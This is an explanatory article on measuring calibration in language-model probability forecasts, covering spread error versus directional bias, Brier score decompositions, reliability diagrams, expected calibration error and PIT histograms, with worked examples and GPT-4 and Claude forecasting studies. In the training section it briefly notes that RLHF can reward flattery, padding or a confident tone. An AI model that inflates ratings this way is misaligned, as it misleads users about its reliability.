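# Spread Error and Directional Bias in Language Model Forecasts

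## Probability forecasts from language models and the two ways they go wrong

A probability forecast assigns a number to an uncertain outcome, such as a 70 percent chance of rain tomorrow or a 10 percent chance that a bridge will take more than three years to build. Most methods for checking such forecasts come from meteorology. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make probability forecasts too. They give odds on elections, ranges for prices, and chances that their own answers are correct.

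These forecasts can go wrong in two ways. In a *spread error*, the stated uncertainty is too large or too small. In a *directional bias*, the forecasts are systematically too high or too low on average. People use the word "overconfidence" for both, and researchers often do too.

### Training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust it to predict each next token. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. When asked to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it names George W. Bush but then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a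 law on internet gambling, and John McCain.

*Post-training* is everything developers do after that. It usually starts with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically follows. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then adjust the language model toward answers that the second model rates highly. The newest component is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems and software tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on post-training, points out that RLHF's weakness is its reliance on a model to rate answers, because flattery or padding can raise the ratings. A confident tone might also raise them, which is one reason to suspect that RLHF distorts forecasts.

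### Getting a probability out of a model

The most direct way to get a probability from a language model is to read the token probabilities it already computes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models questions with lettered options and read the probability of each letter. Without the letters, "Washington" and "George Washington" would split the probability even though they are the same answer, and neither figure would measure how certain the model is of that answer. For open questions, the researchers had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true or false, and read the probability of "true". Both methods require access to the token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their best models.

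A simpler method is to ask the model to state a probability in its answer, such as "73%". This works with any model, and the stated probability is the only one of these signals that an ordinary user sees.

The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, ran each question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Ten runs can only measure confidence in steps of ten percentage points. The result also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero the model repeats its most likely answer, so every frequency is 0 or 1.

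If the answer is a single token and the temperature is one, counting repeated answers estimates the same probability as reading the token probability directly, only more slowly. The two methods differ once the model writes out its reasoning first, because the token probability is then measured after an argument that already points to the answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) documents this effect in models that take images as well as text, where the probability of the final answer rose as the reasoning went on, at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

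Token probabilities also depend on the surrounding text. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers of five open models had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the longer prompt that had originally produced them. With the bare question, the average was below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, so the models looked underconfident. With the longer prompt, it was above the model's accuracy in all 20, so they looked overconfident.

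A model generates a stated probability as text, and nothing forces that number to match the probabilities of the answers themselves. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) reports that a model whose prompt specifies a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads will correctly state 0.7, but its token probabilities for the toss do not match that figure. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), prompts asked models to answer "1" with a given probability, and every model behaved like a step function, jumping from one answer to the other as the requested probability rose instead of mixing them in proportion. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that 300 requests for a single flight destination from Indianapolis produced only two different destinations, while one request for the whole distribution produced 35. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026)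 found similar sampling failures in Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, so greater model size does not remove the problem. Anyone who treats sample frequencies as the model's forecast will therefore tend to see probabilities near 0 and 1, and may diagnose a spread error that the stated numbers do not have.

A model's stated confidence can also be inconsistent with its other answers and with its behavior. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen models for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and then again as one of five labels running from "certain" to "no idea". The rank correlation between the two was 0.126, where 1 would mean the same ordering. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Yet in about 27 percent of those cases, the model declined to answer when a correct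 answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two. Declining makes sense under that scheme only if the chance of being right is below two thirds.

The most reliable signal of a model's confidence depends on the model and the task. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and stated percentages the worst, with a visible preference for multiples of 5. On questions without answer options, though, verbal hedges did better than token probabilities. Stronger models also seem better at expressing their beliefs as a single probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's underlying belief from many of its responses. A single stated probability recovered over 90 percent of that belief's predictive performance for the best models, but much less for weak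 ones. The worst results for stated probabilities come from small models and may not carry over to the leading ones.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as its stated probabilities imply. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its reported probability doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The share of cases in which the event happened is the *base rate*, and the easiest way to be calibrated is to report it every time.

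The usual overall measure is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten forecasts of rain, on three of which it did rain. Take a forecaster with no skill who says 0.3 every time. Each wet occasion contributes (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 and each dry one contributes 0.3² = 0.09, so the score is (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. Always saying 0.5 gives 0.25, and always saying 0 gives 0.30. The actual forecasts scored 0.095. (Brier's own figures are twice as large, because his version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately.)

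The Brier score is popular because it is a *proper scoring rule*. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a rule as proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's honest probability, and as strictly proper if every other report does worse. The algebra for the Brier score is short. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q expects a score of

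p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, a report of 0.9 has 0.25, and a report of 1 has 0.30. Brier remarked that, under his rule, a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". If the score used the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, it would reward false certainty, because the honest report would have an expected score of 0.42, worse than the 0.30 for a report of 1.

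Pretraining also uses a strictly proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Human approval of an answer is not such a rule, so RLHF gives the model no comparable incentive to report honest probabilities.

A proper score does not show what kind of mistake a forecaster made. If the true probability is 0.7, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 both have an expected Brier score of 0.25. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, warn that such scores can hide the direction of a bias, and recommend further diagnostics when the goal is to understand a single forecaster. One such diagnostic is to split the Brier score into parts.

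### Spread error and directional bias

Suppose projects of a certain kind take 20 weeks on average, their lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 weeks, and nobody can predict an individual project any better than that. A well-calibrated 80 percent interval then runs from about 16 to 24 weeks.

One forecaster makes a pure spread error by centring the forecast correctly at 20 weeks but using a standard deviation of 1.5 weeks. The 80 percent interval runs from 18.1 to 21.9 weeks and contains just under half of the projects. Out of 100 projects, about 26 finish before the interval and about 26 finish after it.

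Another forecaster has the right standard deviation but centres the forecast at 16 weeks. The interval, from 12.2 to 19.8 weeks, also contains just under half of the projects. But about 52 in 100 projects take longer than 19.8 weeks, and fewer than 1 in 100 take less than 12.2. The forecaster's error is purely a directional bias toward early finishes.

Spread errors can go the other way as well, with intervals too wide or probabilities too close to 50 percent. Too much certainty is the more confusing case, because it looks different in different kinds of forecast. In a forecast of a quantity it shows up as a distribution that is too *narrow*. In yes-or-no forecasts it shows up as probabilities that are too *spread out*, toward 0 and 1. The same two forecasters show why, once someone asks them whether a project will finish by a given week:

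| Will the project finish by... | Actual frequency | Forecast too narrow | Forecast shifted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| week 18? | 25% | 9% | 75% |
| week 20? | 50% | 50% | 91% |
| week 22? | 75% | 91% | 98% |

The narrow forecast puts too little probability far from 20 weeks, so it gives a probability near zero for finishing by week 18 and near 100 percent for finishing by week 22. Its three answers still average the correct 50 percent. The shifted forecast is too high in every row and averages 88 percent.

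### Two meanings of overconfidence

Someone who asked only about week 22 would see 91 percent from one forecaster and 98 percent from the other, against a true frequency of 75, and would call both overconfident. Psychologists ran into this problem with people long before anyone had it with language models. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated the meanings that the literature had run together. *Overestimation* is thinking that you did better than you did: a student believes he got five quiz questions right and got three. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty that your belief is accurate. When people give 90 percent intervals for quantities such as the length of the Nile, the intervals contain the true value less than half the time. (A further meaning, *overplacement*, is wrongly ranking yourself above other people, and it plays no part here.)

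Overprecision is a spread error, while overestimation is a directional bias that concerns only a person's own performance, control or chance of success. Forecasters can also have directional biases that don't involve their view of themselves, such as a lean toward early finishes or toward "yes".

People can even make one error without the other. Moore and Healy imagine 100 students who are each at least 90 percent sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, when 20 percent of them scored above 5. These students are overprecise about a low score, but they don't overestimate how well they did.

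The most common experimental design cannot separate overprecision from overestimation. Of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy reviewed, about 74 percent asked for confidence in single answers. A typical study asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then asked for the probability, from 50 to 100 percent, that they had answered correctly. On that scale, being too certain means being too sure of having answered correctly, so overprecision and overestimation are the same number. Much of the evidence on language models comes from a similar design, in which the model answers a question and gives a probability that its answer is correct. Moore and Healy suggest asking instead about performance over a whole set of questions, where a person can underestimate their score and still be too certain of the estimate.

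They add that overestimation on hard questions does not by itself show a general tendency to overrate oneself. A student who expects 5 out of 10 before a quiz, and has only a vague sense afterwards of how it went, should settle on an estimate between 5 and that impression. This estimate will be too high on average when the quiz is hard and too low when it is easy. A test made up only of hard questions therefore cannot rule out this explanation.

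### Two repairs

The two errors need different corrections. Doubling the standard deviation corrects the narrow project forecast, while moving it earlier or later would make it worse. Moving the shifted forecast four weeks later corrects it. Someone who noticed only that its 80 percent intervals contained half the projects might widen them instead. An interval with the same centre would have to run from about 9.5 to 22.5 weeks to contain 80 percent of projects. That is 13 weeks wide, when a correctly centred interval would need fewer than 8, and nearly every miss would still be an overrun.

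The same is true of the yes-or-no forecasts. Pulling every probability toward 50 percent can turn the narrow forecaster's 9 and 91 percent into the correct 25 and 75. But it cannot lower the shifted forecaster's 75 percent for week 18 to the correct 25, because 25 is on the other side of 50.

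## Reliability diagrams and the parts of the Brier score

A *reliability diagram* plots how often events happened against the probabilities a forecaster gave them. To draw one, an analyst sorts the forecasts into *bins* by stated probability, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent. Each bin becomes a point whose horizontal position is the average stated probability in the bin and whose vertical position is the share of those events that happened. As the Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams* explains, perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the stated probabilities were too high, and a point above it means they were too low.

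For the project forecaster with the narrow distribution, the curve through the answers for weeks 18, 20 and 22 starts above the diagonal, crosses it at 50 percent and ends below it. The curve is flatter than the diagonal because the forecaster's probabilities are too extreme. For the forecaster who expected early finishes, all three points lie below the diagonal, which indicates a directional bias. Someone who hedged and gave 40, 50 and 60 percent for the same weeks would produce a curve steeper than the diagonal, because the actual frequencies rise by 50 points while the stated probabilities rise by only 20.

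Analysts usually draw a histogram beside the curve to show how many forecasts each bin holds. *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, advises trusting the curve less where bins hold few forecasts. It also treats a U-shaped histogram, with most forecasts near 0 or 100 percent, as grounds for more confidence in the forecasts. But a forecaster whose probabilities are too extreme also produces a U shape, so that shape is weak evidence without the curve.

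### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score splits into parts that correspond to distances on this diagram. Take one bin, in which every forecast was pₖ and the event happened in a share oₖ of cases. The mean squared error in the bin is

oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ² = (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ).

This is the same algebra that makes the Brier score proper, with an observed frequency in place of a belief. The next step is to average over all bins, weighting each by its number of forecasts. The first part becomes the average squared distance from the diagonal. For the second part, note that the average of oₖ is the base rate ō, and that the average of oₖ² exceeds ō² by the variance of the oₖ. The average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) is therefore ō(1 − ō) minus the average of (oₖ − ō)². Together:

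Brier score = average of (pₖ − oₖ)² − average of (oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

= reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1973. The *reliability term* penalizes miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. *Resolution* rewards a forecaster for sorting cases into groups in which events happen at different frequencies. *Uncertainty* depends only on the events and is largest when half of them happen.

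Suppose a forecaster makes 200 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 60 | +20 points |
| 40% | 100 | 30 | +10 points |

The first group has a mean squared error of 0.28 and the second 0.22, so the Brier score is 0.25. The base rate is 45 percent, which gives an uncertainty of 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475. Both observed frequencies lie 15 points from the base rate, so resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. The reliability term is (0.2² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.025. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty equals the Brier score, 0.025 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.25.

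Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that each part is also a difference between the scores of two forecasts. Replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed for it, so that 80 percent becomes 60 and 40 becomes 30, lowers the score from 0.25 to 0.225. That improvement is the reliability term. Forecasting the base rate of 45 percent every time would score 0.2475, and the corrected forecasts beat this by 0.0225, which is the resolution. The original forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones but still score worse than the base rate, because their reliability term is larger than their resolution.

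Raw Brier scores mislead when the base rates differ. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, describes two diagnosticians who judged different pools of patients. In the first pool, 10 percent of the patients had the disease, and in the second, 45 percent did. The first diagnostician had the better (lower) raw score, 0.13 against 0.23, but subtracting the uncertainty term leaves 0.04 for the first and −0.0175 for the second. The first therefore did worse than a constant forecast at the pool's base rate, and the second did better.

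Zhu and Ebert point out that a statistical correction can always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution, because relabelling the forecasts adds no information about the events. Resolution also ignores the direction of the forecasts. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, a 2026 paper on classifiers, gives the extreme case of a forecaster who always says 0 when the event happens and 1 when it doesn't. These forecasts have the highest possible resolution and a reliability term of 1.

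### Splitting the reliability term

The reliability term does not separate directional bias from spread error. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, describe it as a summary of "the unconditional and conditional bias", and one more step pulls these apart. The average of any squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to the gaps pₖ − oₖ, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, this gives

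reliability = (mean forecast − base rate)² + variance of the gaps across bins.

The first part is the squared directional bias. In the example, the mean forecast is 60 percent and the base rate is 45 percent, so this part is 0.15² = 0.0225. The gaps of 20 and 10 points each lie 5 points from their mean, so their variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. The reliability term is the sum, 0.025, and nine tenths of it is directional.

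The split shows which correction will work better. Subtracting 15 points from every forecast gives 65 and 25 percent, and the Brier score falls to 0.2275. A small spread error remains, because 65 and 25 are slightly more extreme than the frequencies of 60 and 30. Pulling the original forecasts toward 50 percent helps much less. The best such correction halves each forecast's distance from 50, which gives 65 and 45 percent and a score of 0.2375.

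For the project forecasters, the split matches how their errors were constructed. The narrow forecaster's three answers have a reliability term of 0.017, all of it from the variance of the gaps. The early forecaster's term is 0.157, of which 0.144 is directional.

The variance part needs more care than the directional part because it has no sign, so hedging and excessive certainty both raise it. It also includes errors that are not spread errors. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulates a forecaster who faces six kinds of event, with true probabilities of 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 percent. The forecaster states the first five correctly but says 100 percent for the last. The true reliability term is 0.034. The mean gap between stated and true probabilities is 7.5 points, so only 0.006 of the term is directional and the remaining five sixths count as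 variance. The curve on the diagram would show that the forecaster is wrong in only one category.

### Yates's covariance decomposition

The psychologist Frank Yates proposed a decomposition that needs no bins. Write f for the forecasts and d for the outcomes, coded as 1 or 0. Expanding the mean squared difference gives

Brier score = Var(f) + Var(d) − 2 Cov(f, d) + (mean forecast − base rate)².

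The variance of the outcomes is the uncertainty term from before. The last term is the squared directional bias, which Yates calls "reliability-in-the-large". He notes that a large value may come from ignorance of how common the event is, or merely from a habit of answering high or low. The covariance measures whether forecasts are higher when the event happens, and unlike resolution, it is negative when they are lower. In the example, the four terms add up to 0.04 + 0.2475 − 0.06 + 0.0225 = 0.25.

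The covariance divided by the variance of the forecasts measures spread error. It is the slope of the best straight line through the outcomes on a reliability diagram. Here the slope is 0.03 / 0.04 = 0.75, which matches the observed rise from 30 to 60 percent as the stated probability goes from 40 to 80 percent. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts vary more than they should. Seasonal forecasters use a similar line. According to an ECMWF guide, Weisheimer and Palmer fit a line to the reliability curve, weighting each bin by its size, and estimate the uncertainty of the slope by resampling. They then sort forecasts into five categories, from "perfect" to "dangerously useless".

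Yates advised forecasters to keep the variance of their forecasts small, but only as far as they could without reducing their covariance with the outcomes, so this variance is not a spread error in its own right. Vieira (2026) rewrites the formula to make this trade-off clearer in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*. The first term is the squared difference between the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes, the second measures how far the covariance falls short of its maximum, and the third is the squared directional bias. All three are zero for a perfect forecaster, who gives a probability of 1 to everything that happens and 0 to everything else.

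In the example, Vieira's first term is 0.089 for the original forecasts of 80 and 40 percent, but rises to 0.121 for the calibrated forecasts of 60 and 30 percent. It rises because calibrated forecasts vary much less than outcomes do when the questions are hard and the forecaster's knowledge is limited. Using this term to measure spread error would therefore reward excessive certainty.

### The recalibration line

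A straight line on a diagram of probabilities has an awkward feature: it can lead to corrected probabilities below 0 or above 100 percent. Analysts therefore often fit the line to *log-odds*. The odds of an event are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A probability of 50 percent has log-odds of 0, 80 percent has 1.39, and 20 percent has −1.39. The recalibration line is

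log-odds of the observed frequency = intercept + slope × log-odds of the stated probability.

Logistic regression estimates both numbers from the individual outcomes, without bins. Siegert lists it among the recalibration methods that avoid the overfitting caused by many small groups. A calibrated forecaster has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50%. A negative intercept lowers every probability, which corrects forecasts that are too high.

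The narrow project forecaster has a slope of 0.47 and an intercept of 0, which correctly indicates a spread error and no directional bias. The early forecaster has a slope of 0.81 and an intercept of −1.92. The large intercept correctly indicates directional bias, but the slope also indicates some excess certainty, even though the forecaster's distribution had exactly the correct width. This happens because moving a bell curve by four weeks changes some log-odds more than others, which lowers the slope. A slope moderately below 1 is therefore weak evidence of a spread error when the intercept is far from 0.

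The intercept can also be misleading, because it describes the correction at a stated probability of 50 percent, and a forecaster may never state anything close to that. Suppose a forecaster gives only probabilities of 70, 80 and 90 percent, in equal numbers, and the fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0. The corrected probabilities are 60, 67 and 75 percent, so the forecasts are 13 points too high on average despite the zero intercept. If the intercept were 0.69 instead, the corrected probabilities would be 75, 80 and 86 percent, and the average forecast would be almost exactly right.

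The slope and intercept therefore have to be read together, over the range of probabilities the forecaster used. To check for directional bias directly, one can compare the mean forecast with the base rate, or refit the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. The refitted intercept is the constant shift in log-odds that makes the mean forecast equal to the base rate. For the 200 forecasts in the worked example, the ordinary line has a slope of 0.70 and an intercept of −0.56, while the refitted intercept is −0.73.

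### What expected calibration error leaves out

Research on language models more often reports the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. It has a simple relationship to directional bias. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

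ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) |pₖ − oₖ| ≥ |Σ (nₖ/N)(pₖ − oₖ)| = |mean forecast − base rate|,

where nₖ is the number of forecasts in a bin and N is the total. The ECE is always at least as large as the absolute directional bias.

The ECE equals the size of the directional bias exactly when every bin with a gap errs in the same direction. In the worked example, both are 15 points. For the narrow project forecaster, the ECE is about 11 points and the directional bias is zero. If a paper reports only an ECE of 11 points, the directional bias could be anywhere from zero to 11 points in either direction.

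If the ECE equals the directional bias, all the gaps have the same sign, but they can differ in size, so there may still be a spread error. In the worked example, the gaps are 20 and 10 points, and the slope is well below 1. The gaps also may not come from a directional tendency. The forecaster above with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5 has an ECE equal to its directional bias only because all of its stated probabilities were above 50 percent. A model that gives confidence only between 70 and 100 percent can produce the same pattern.

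The choice of bins also affects the comparison. Merging two bins can lower the ECE, because gaps of opposite sign cancel, but it can never raise it. With a single bin, the ECE equals the absolute directional bias for any forecaster.

### Bins and small samples

Language models, like weather models, can give many different probabilities, so the analyst has to choose how to bin them. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) examined one-day forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, on 86 days in the summer of 2016. For one forecasting method, dividing the probability scale into 9, 10 or 11 equal bins produced very different reliability diagrams.

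The parts of the Brier score also change with the number of bins. Stephenson and colleagues calculated them for 4,928 forecasts of sea surface temperature with 1, 2, 5 and 10 bins, and found that both reliability and resolution grew as bins were added. With few bins, the three parts added up to as much as 25 percent more than the true Brier score of 0.19, because the formula assumes that all forecasts in a bin are identical. Stephenson and colleagues account for the difference with two extra terms, one for the variance of the forecasts within bins and one for their covariance with the outcomes. The difference is often small with ten bins. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, puts it at no more than about 0.002 for agents with 350 predictions each.

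The directional part of the reliability term does not have this problem, because it depends only on the mean forecast and the base rate, which are the same however the analyst draws the bins. With one bin, the directional part is the whole reliability term, and splitting that bin further can only add variance to the term.

A small sample causes a different distortion. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 50 percent 25 times will typically see the event happen in a share of cases about 8 points away from 50. Squaring such deviations never gives a negative number, so chance inflates the reliability term. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, established that the standard formulas overestimate reliability and underestimate uncertainty, while resolution can err either way. They also proved that no unbiased decomposition exists, but proposed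 one with smaller biases. Their correction subtracts

(1/N) Σ nₖoₖ(1 − oₖ) / (nₖ − 1)

from the reliability term, with matching changes to the other two parts. In the worked example it lowers reliability from 0.0250 to 0.0227.

In his 2013 paper, Siegert tested the correction on his forecaster with six categories, using 250 forecasts at a time and 100 repetitions. The standard formula overestimated the reliability term by 0.0032 on average, about a tenth of its true value, while the corrected formula underestimated it by 0.0012. Corrected values can also be negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the standard decomposition overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. An analyst who recalibrates forecasts with the same outcomes used to judge them is fitting some of the noise.

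This noise adds more to the variance of the gaps than to the directional part, because deviations in separate bins are as likely to be positive as negative and mostly cancel in the mean gap. With ten equally noisy bins, about one tenth of the inflation goes into the directional part and nine tenths into the variance part. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 200 forecasts across ten bins might show a reliability term of about 0.01, nearly all of it in the variance part. A small study with many bins will therefore tend to understate the directional share.

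Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a reliability diagram that sets the bins automatically. Their method, CORP, assumes only that the observed frequency should not fall as the stated probability rises. It groups the forecasts by *isotonic regression*, which sorts them by stated probability and starts with each distinct value as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, the method merges the two, until the frequencies never fall. For the European Centre's rain forecasts in Niamey, it merged all stated probabilities between 17 and 38 percent into a group where rain fell 12.5 percent of the time, and those between 40 and 81 percent into a group where it fell 48.1 percent of the time.

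The resulting measure of miscalibration equals Murphy's reliability term whenever the observed frequencies for the distinct forecast values already rise or stay level as the forecast increases. Otherwise the two can differ, most of all when events happen less often the higher the forecast probability. Isotonic regression then merges all the forecasts into one group at the base rate, so their discrimination is zero. The European Centre's forecasts had a miscalibration of 0.066 and a discrimination of 0.044, so they scored 0.266, while always forecasting the base rate would have scored 0.244.

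Dimitriadis and colleagues also add bands to show how far the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance. For a small sample, a program simulates the outcomes many times as if the stated probabilities were correct, and redraws the curve each time. The bands require the cases to be independent, which ten questions about one election are not. The method also doesn't remove the inflation from small samples, because its measure of miscalibration can never be negative.

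Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, recommend this version of the diagram. They also show that yes-or-no events are the easiest case because many otherwise different definitions of calibration coincide for them. Forecasts of quantities need other checks, such as the PIT histograms that Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe.

Unlike the base rate of rain, the base rate of "yes" across a mix of questions about elections, share prices and epidemics depends partly on their wording. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the calibration and discrimination terms change with which answer is listed first. They suggest averaging over the possible orderings.

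### GPT-4 on prediction-market questions

*Are language models good at making predictions?*, by the blogger dynomight (2023), was an early use of these tools on a language model. It used 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold, all resolved after January 1, 2022, the stated end of GPT-4's training data. The blogger prompted GPT-4 to act as an expert forecaster, give each question a probability and assign it to a category such as sports or science.

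Events to which GPT-4 gave a 20 percent chance happened about 35 to 40 percent of the time, and events to which it gave 80 percent happened about 60 to 75 percent of the time. Dynomight called this overconfidence. It is a spread error. The curve is flatter than the diagonal, since the observed frequency rises by only 20 to 40 points while the stated probability rises by 60. The gaps at the two ends have opposite signs, so they at least partly cancel in the average. A general lean toward "yes" would have put both points below the diagonal.

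Dynomight then split the Brier score for each of 16 categories into calibration and "refinement", and split refinement into uncertainty minus resolution. This is Murphy's decomposition. GPT-4 had scored better on politics than on science, even after allowing for question difficulty. One reader wondered whether the model had picked up political news from after the cutoff. Dynomight could not rule this out, but said that leaked answers should mainly improve resolution, whereas the advantage in politics was mostly in calibration.

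The results by category are less reliable than the overall curve. Dynomight used 20 bins for each category, so each bin held about 16 questions on average. For a category of average size with forecasts in every bin, chance alone would add roughly 0.01 to the calibration term. The questions also varied in quality. Some consisted only of "stonk" or "test question", and others were about whether a user would reach a New York airport by two o'clock. GPT-4's calibration was good on sports and very poor on personal questions of this kind.

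Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, ran a similar analysis on questions from the market Polymarket, without giving the models access to search. For a Claude Opus model and about 1,500 questions that resolved after its training data ended, they report a reliability term of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215. Resolution exceeds reliability, so the model did better than always forecasting the base rate, though only by about 0.02. Perfect recalibration would have improved the Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Most of the error came from the difficulty of the questions and the model's limited ability to separate likely events from unlikely ones.

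The square of the model's directional bias cannot exceed the reliability term, 0.012, so the mean forecast was at most about 11 percentage points from the base rate. It may have been much closer, but Li and colleagues did not separate the contribution of directional bias from that of the variance of the gaps.

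## PIT histograms and intervals for forecasts of quantities

A forecast of a quantity, such as the length of a project or the number of deaths in an accident, spreads probability over many possible values. An analyst could turn such a forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each threshold, and draw a reliability diagram for each. Analysts more commonly check where in the forecast distribution the outcome fell.

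### The PIT value

The *PIT value* (short for "probability integral transform") is the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. Suppose someone's forecast for the length of a project is a bell curve centred on 20 weeks, with a standard deviation of 3 weeks, and the project takes 23 weeks. The PIT value is 0.84, because 84 percent of a bell curve's probability lies below one standard deviation above its centre. If the project had taken 16 weeks, the PIT value would have been 0.09.

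If the forecasts are correct, a tenth of all outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, so a tenth of the PIT values are below 0.1. The same holds for every other percentile. Formally, let F(y) be the probability that the forecast gives to values at or below y. If the outcome Y really follows F, and F has no jumps, then for any u between 0 and 1

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = F(F⁻¹(u)) = u.

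The PIT values are therefore uniform, and their histogram is flat apart from sampling noise. This holds for distributions of any shape and in any units, so one histogram can combine forecasts in weeks, dollars and deaths. This is useful for language models because researchers usually test them on a mixture of questions.

### Reading the histogram

The project forecasters from the first section produce the basic shapes of PIT histograms. Actual project lengths average 20 weeks with a standard deviation of 3 weeks. The table shows the percentage of each forecaster's PIT values in each fifth of the scale. It also includes a new forecaster whose distribution is twice as wide as it should be.

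| PIT value | Correct | Too narrow | Too wide | Shifted early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 34 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 11 | 26 | 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 10 | 39 | 8 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20 | 11 | 26 | 17 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 20 | 34 | 5 | 69 |

The narrow forecasts produce a U-shaped histogram, because too many outcomes land in the tails. The wide forecasts produce a hump, and the shifted forecasts produce a slope. The slope rises to the right here because projects take longer than forecast, and it would fall if the forecasts were too high. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, give the same three readings, but say only that a U "often" means the distributions are too narrow. A forecaster whose forecasts are much too early on half the projects and much too late on the rest would also produce a U.

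The mean and variance of the PIT values summarize these shapes. *The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the scores software package, compares the mean with 1/2 to detect bias and the variance with 1/12 (about 0.083) to detect a wrong width. This correctly diagnoses the narrow and wide forecasters, which both have a mean of 0.5 and have variances of 0.148 and 0.032 respectively. The shifted forecaster has a mean of 0.83, which correctly indicates bias. Its width is exactly right, but its variance is only 0.041, which taken alone would suggest a distribution that is far too wide. The variance is low because PIT values cannot exceed 1, so a large shift squeezes them together at one end.

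A further transformation removes this problem when the errors follow a bell curve. It replaces each PIT value with the point on a standard bell curve that has that much probability below it, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so 0.84 becomes 1 again. For the narrow forecaster, the transformed values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, so the intervals need to be twice as wide. For the shifted forecaster, the mean is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 1, so the forecasts need to move by 1.33 standard deviations, or four weeks.

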